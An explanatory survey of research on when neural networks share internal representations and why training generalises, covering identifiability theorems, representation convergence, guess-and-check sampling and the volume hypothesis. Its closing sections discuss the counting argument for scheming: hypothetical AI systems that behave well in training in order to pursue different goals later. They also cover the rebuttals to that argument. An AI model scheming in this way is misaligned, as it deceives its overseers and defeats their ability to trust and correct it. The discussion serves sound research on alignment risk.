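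Real models look more regular than this theorem guarantees. In plots of the whole space, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest". Without the diversity condition, the theorem guarantees parallel differences only within the part of the space that affects predictions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the condition may hold in practice, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours the more regular solutions.

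*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) shows that how closely a network's outputs determine the representation at an internal layer depends on how much the later layers stretch or compress distances.

### Nearly identical predictions

Separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities, and small differences in probability can accompany large internal differences. Suppose two models give three tokens the logits (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Both models give the first token a probability of 99.3%, and the KL divergence between them is 0.033. If we double all the logits, the divergence falls to 0.00045, even though the differences between the models' logits for the other two tokens double.

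Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, build two models on this principle. In the two-dimensional case, each label's output embedding points in its own direction, and the hidden vectors for that label cluster around that direction. The second model arranges the labels in a different order around the circle and moves each cluster with its label. Each input keeps its most likely label, but the labels next to it change. Lengthening all the output embeddings makes those neighbouring labels very unlikely in both models without moving the hidden vectors. The last column shows the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates the two representations.

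| Length of output embeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Two models can come arbitrarily close to the lowest cross-entropy on data with one label per input and still have representations that are far from linearly related.

Nielsen and colleagues then define a distance between models that, when small, guarantees similar representations. It compares differences between log-probabilities, rescales them by how much they normally vary, and measures how much the mismatch varies over inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε and the representation has M dimensions, the dissimilarity of suitably transformed representations is at most 2Mε. The transformation removes differences that can remain between models with identical predictions under the earlier theorem. Very unlikely labels still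 count toward the distance, so it stays near 1.32 at every length in the constructed example.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Dissimilarity near 1 means that two representations have almost nothing in common, so the bound is useful only if the distance ε is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. For a model with 768 dimensions, that limit is about 0.00065. In one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional representations, the distance was about 1.55, far above the limit of 0.25. The classifiers had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but trucks lay between cars and ships in one model's representation and between cars and horses in the other's. In a simpler classification task, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations.

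*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) finds that a student distilled by minimising KL divergence can match its teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's representations. Students trained to match differences between logits preserved these concepts better.

### Recovering individual variables

A linear map can still mix several meaningful variables in each hidden unit. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when training recovers the variables themselves. In its model, hidden causes z determine the label probabilities through softmax(Wz). The rank of W, after removing the shift that doesn't change the softmax output, is the number of independent combinations of causes that affect those probabilities. If the representation has at least that many dimensions, the best possible network represents those combinations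 linearly, and the loss doesn't constrain any extra dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In experiments with eight relevant combinations, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and both predicted almost perfectly with eight or more.

Zhou and Klindt prove that individual causes are recoverable in two cases. In the "complete" case, there are as many units as causes, and both causes and activations are non-negative. If activations also have a fixed variance within each class and training favours the smallest activity, each unit represents one cause, up to order and scale. In the "sparse" case, only a few causes are active at once, and a further step of sparse decomposition can separate them even when there are more causes than dimensions, provided no two sparse combinations share the same representation. The second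 result may help explain why sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a few active features, often find interpretable ones, but it does not show that real text or images have causes of this kind.

### Degeneracy in thousands of recurrent networks

Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 of them on four tasks: remembering recent signals, comparing two pulses after a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking position from movements. They trained all networks on a given task to the same loss threshold, then measured degeneracy, the variation between networks, at three levels.

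- **Behaviour:** the standard deviation of the networks' losses on longer sequences, usually twice the normal length. In the comparison task, they doubled the delay instead.
- **Dynamics:** the average difference between the rules by which hidden states change. For each network, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next step of its activity in an expanded space, then compared rules after the best rotation or reflection.
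- **Weights:** the distance between recurrent weight matrices after the best reordering of the units.

| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Less varied | More varied | Less varied |
| Feature learning | Less varied | More varied | More varied |
| Network width | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |

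To make tasks more complex, the researchers added input and output channels, lengthened the delay, or required a second output. Harder tasks seem to leave fewer dynamics that work, but they also push the weights further from their random starting values, which may explain why the final weights differ more. The weight measure also counts some differences that don't affect what a network does. Because these networks use tanh, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing connections changes the weights but not the network's function.

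Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on its random initial ones. Wider networks usually do less of it, so Huang and colleagues held its strength fixed when they varied the width. More feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike in training but their performance on longer sequences more varied, possibly because they overfitted the training task. Another measure, based on the geometry of the hidden states, responded differently to the four factors than the dynamics did.

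In a summary for general readers, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise using larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks to find common mechanisms. Researchers who want to model differences between individuals can use smaller networks or less feature learning.

### Evidence that representations converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even between vision and language models. One test uses 1,024 captioned images. For each one, it counts how many of the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model match the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance.

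*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some other similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider models score higher by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the comparison, and counted only similarity above the shuffled level. Over 204 pairs of models, this reduced the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score based on all pairwise similarities, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

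In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) find that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all the samples in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models shared. This score also rose with model size and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score. When they also required the distances to match closely, so that a 1% difference reduced a shared link's weight to 37%, less than 6% of the agreement remained at either scale. A test this strict must lower the scores, but it also flattened their rise with model size.

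Part of the similarity may come from a common architecture rather than from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models' representations had a CKA similarity of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) looks for a shared space in different people's brain recordings without using a model's features to define it.

### Which claims are compatible

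Braun and colleagues show that networks with the same outputs can have different representations. The convergence studies examine the networks that training usually produces, so both findings can hold if training usually leads to a small part of the solution set. Braun and colleagues propose robustness to noisy weights as one possible reason for this, since it ties the representation to the task.

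The theorem on next-token predictors cannot explain the shared neighbours. A vision model and a language model have different outputs, and even when two language models have the same outputs, the permitted linear map can change which inputs are closest. If separately trained models still share neighbours, the cause must be something else, such as the data, the architecture or the training procedure. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a partly heuristic explanation based on the data. In this account, the start of a document and its continuation share an author's style, so next-token prediction uses some dimensions for style, and language models need large scale to align well with vision models.

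Convergence in neighbours is also compatible with the variation among recurrent networks, where larger networks were also more alike. But the evidence conflicts with the stronger claims that equal performance implies the same internal geometry and that similar representations prove two systems compute the same function. Gröger et al. and You et al. still disagree about whether convergence is mainly local, but both find little agreement on exact distances.

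## Zero-error networks drawn at random

Networks with the same training loss can do well or badly on new data, and gradient descent usually finds ones that do well. Gradient descent may be biased towards these networks, as it is towards large margins in linear classifiers, or they may be so common that almost any method would find one. To test which explanation is right, researchers replace training with **guess and check**. They draw all the weights at random, check whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and draw again if it doesn't. They compare the accepted networks with trained ones on new data.

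### Counting weights and counting functions

Suppose a network's weights are three random bits, a, b and c. Its output is c on the first input and c OR (a AND b) on the second. The only training example requires an output of 0 on the first input, so guess and check accepts a draw only when c = 0. The output on the second input is then a AND b, which is 0 for three of the four settings of a and b.

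Two functions fit the training example, one giving 0 on the second input and the other giving 1. Counting the functions equally would give each a probability of 50%, but randomly drawn weights that fit the example produce the first function 75% of the time. Guess and check, which uses no gradient descent, therefore does better than chance if the correct answer is 0 and worse if it is 1.

The result also depends on how the experimenter draws the bits. If each bit is 1 with 90% probability, a AND b is 1 in 81% of draws.

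### The volume hypothesis

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, that the bias of neural networks may come from differences in volume between regions of low loss, "with good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes". The volume of a set of solutions is the probability that guess and check returns one of them. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had provided some earlier evidence by estimating volumes for a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among settings with no training errors, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy.

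In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) describe a strong form of the hypothesis, in which training reaches each solution with a probability exactly proportional to its chance of being drawn at random, adjusted for its loss. They consider this probably false for real networks. They find a weaker form more plausible, in which volume determines the region where training ends and the optimiser affects where in that region it stops.

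### Sixteen handwritten digits

Chiang and colleagues compared guess and check with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on small image classifiers. Networks from the two methods had similar test accuracy when their training loss, corrected for the size of the weights, was similar.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 networks based on LeNet, an early convolutional design. Each network had to label 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 correctly.

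| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 study | 83.6% |
| SGD from a standard initialisation | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large logits. Once the network labels every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD almost stops while the margin is still small. Guess and check avoids this problem because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number leaves a ReLU network's labels unchanged. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess and check, test accuracy improved in almost every case.

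They also varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks did better with SGD but about the same with guess and check. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and worse or no better with SGD. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helped guess and check too, but that finding depended on how they corrected the loss when comparing networks of different widths.

These experiments have to be small, because random guesses between two digits are all correct once in 65,536 tries for 16 images and once in 4.3 billion for 32. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images, so their results don't show what random networks would do with more data.

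### Proofs about width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove results for matrix factorisation, where a network must recover a whole matrix from a few measurements. For the earlier 2 × 2 matrix with three entries known to be 1, guess and check draws the factors at random, multiplies them, and accepts the product if it nearly matches the known entries.

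If the factors are very wide, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so matching three of them gives no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that, as the width k grows, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. Gradient descent from small weights provably does well in some of the same cases, so this result is the first proof that gradient descent can beat guess and check.

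Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, because repeated multiplication stretches one direction far more than the others. If three entries of a two-by-two rank-one matrix are 1, the fourth must also be 1. For a rank-one target and suitable measurements, Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a poor result falls at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows.

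Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices agree with both theorems. However, the width theorem excludes ReLU, and the depth theorem covers only linear networks whose random weights are rescaled to keep the size of their product fixed.

Peleg and Hein found that depth made guess and check perform worse. One possible reason for the difference is that products of many random matrices tend to be close to rank one, which helps when the target is also rank one. Similarly, an AND of five random bits is 0 for 31 of the 32 possible settings, which helps only when the correct answer is 0.

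### The volume around a trained network

Guess and check is impractical for large networks, but researchers can estimate the volume around a trained network. Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the KL divergence from the original predictions reaches 0.01. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate that a random initialisation would land in this neighbourhood about once in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) draws.

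This tiny number is compatible with the volume hypothesis, since networks that generalise badly could be rarer still. To compare the two kinds, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, then trained a "poisoned" copy with an extra loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both networks fitted the training data. The poisoned one ended with the smaller neighbourhood, as the hypothesis predicts, but earlier in training its neighbourhood had been the larger.

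The volume estimates are very sensitive to error. With 3.4 million weights, making a neighbourhood 1% narrower in every direction shrinks its volume by a factor of about 10^14,800. Most random directions also miss the few long ones that contribute most of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose correct for this by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

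The number of neighbourhoods matters too. If one good neighbourhood has a volume of 1,000 and 10,000 bad ones have a volume of 1 each, a random draw is ten times as likely to land in a bad one. Measurements around individual networks cannot rule this out.

### Up to 600 training images

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates the combined volume of all zero-error solutions. Every weight in its networks is either −1 or +1, so volume is a count of weight settings. The smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

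The researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics for estimating counts too large to find by enumeration. The algorithm keeps an estimate, g, of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy.

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies.
2. If the old combination has an estimated count of g and the new one g′, accept the change with probability g/g′, or always if g′ is smaller than g.
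3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a fixed factor, which makes later visits to it less likely.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and continue.

The walk can visit rare and common combinations equally often only if the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The largest runs took almost four weeks.

The table gives results for the smallest network. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors, and "trained" is the average accuracy after gradient training on the full dataset with Adam.

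| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the number of images rose from 30 to 600, the advantage of training fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. It also fell for a deeper network, for a wider network, and when training used small batches. In four of the twelve comparisons, however, the advantage grew again between 300 and 600 images.

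The conclusion also depends on how one measures the advantage. On MNIST, the random networks in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images, but 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Pakman and colleagues use the trend to reconcile earlier results. Peleg and Hein, using at most 32 images, found a large advantage for SGD. *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used larger datasets and found that typical low-loss networks often did at least as well as carefully trained ones, though in one example this no longer held once the networks were wide enough.

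Pakman and colleagues do not present their networks as models of large-scale training. Even 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set, and a network with 76,000 binary weights is very different from a language model with billions of continuous ones.

### A small solution inside a large network

A theorem from October 2026 covers continuous weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the training data. Suppose a smaller network of width w and depth d could also produce the correct outputs. With n training examples, the random network's error rate is then, with high probability, at most about

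wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The reason is that the large network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways. Suppose the large network has W = 100 units per layer and the small one has w = 5. In a typical layer, the five units that copy the small network need nearly the right incoming weights, including weights near zero from the units they should ignore. That restricts about 500 weights. The other 9,500 can take almost any value because they don't affect the output. A solution that uses all 100 units to memorise the data has far less freedom.

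Madhow and Wang prove a weaker bound for training data with some wrong labels. Both bounds grow with W, so for a fixed amount of data they give no guarantee once the network is wide enough. They therefore don't contradict the proof that width can ruin guess and check.

### The counting argument for scheming

A similar question about volume arises in a dispute over AI safety. A schemer, or deceptively aligned model, is a hypothetical AI system that behaves well in training because this will help it pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for expecting such systems:

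1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward, since behaving well for now serves that goal.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers get a high reward.
4. Other things equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

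*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can give any output on other inputs. There are therefore more functions that only memorise, so by that reasoning training should produce one of them.

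Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training data. Only about one in 10^(1.85 × 10⁸) of these functions is right on more than half of the other problems, yet trained networks do generalise. Networks can also represent bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite poisoned networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data.

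They conclude that the mistake is using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. They reject the looser version of the argument because it also relies on this principle.

### What to count

Critics of the essay, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, answer that the addition example counts functions when it should count programs or weight settings. Many more of these produce a simple function than a complex one, because a simple function leaves more of the program or the weights free to vary. On this view, a correct counting argument predicts that networks generalise and could still predict scheming.

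Suppose every program has 20 bits. Good behavior requires specific values for 12 of them, so 2⁸ = 256 programs behave well. Scheming requires specific values for 10 bits, which handle planning and deception, and five more bits specify the schemer's goal. Each of the 32 possible goals leaves five bits free, so there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 schemers. If the goal takes up all ten remaining bits, there are 1,024 goals with one program each, which again makes 1,024 schemers.

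The number of goals therefore cancels out. Schemers outnumber well-behaved programs here only because planning and deception take 10 bits and good behaviour takes 12. If planning and deception took 14 bits, there would be 64 schemers and 256 well-behaved programs.

Belrose and Pope expect scheming to require a lot of machinery that a network's task doesn't. They argue that training adapts the whole network to its task and is unlikely to build general planning machinery whose goal can be swapped. One commenter responds that a very capable system would need the ability to plan and deceive anyway, so an argument about such systems should assume they have it. Nobody knows how much of a real network's zero-error parameter space produces scheming.

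*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (May 2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to make a more general objection. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is ⅓ if one picks the chord's two end points at random, ½ if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle, and ¼ if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. A commenter replies that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of drawing minds. The post's author answers that this is itself a counting argument about ways of drawing minds.

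### Where the sampling results apply

Guess and check supports the critics on one point. With 600 training images, typical random zero-error networks labelled 75% of new digits correctly, whereas a function drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data would get about 10%. The random networks were found without gradient descent, so the addition argument fails largely because it counts functions instead of weights. Its failure does not refute an argument that counts weights.

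But even an exact count of weights would not give the probability of a training outcome. With 16 digits, SGD regularly reached solutions whose accuracy was uncommon among random ones. We therefore can't reliably infer that training will probably produce a property, desirable or not, from the fact that most solutions have it. Training a language model to behave well also starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones, which changes the relevant distribution again.

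More training data may not help against scheming. In the digit experiments, the test images were of the same kind as the training images, so each additional training image excluded some networks that would have failed the test. A schemer, by definition, behaves well on all examples like those in training, so adding more of these examples need not reduce the share of schemers among the remaining solutions.

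The experiments also do not support Belrose and Pope's estimate that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting one argument for scheming does not make it unlikely. Belrose and Pope give other reasons, such as a bias of networks towards functions that change little when their inputs change, but these concern behaviour that none of the experiments tested.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct measurement: estimating the share of initialisations that lead to a given behaviour after training. This would count starting points instead of solutions and so include the effect of the optimiser.
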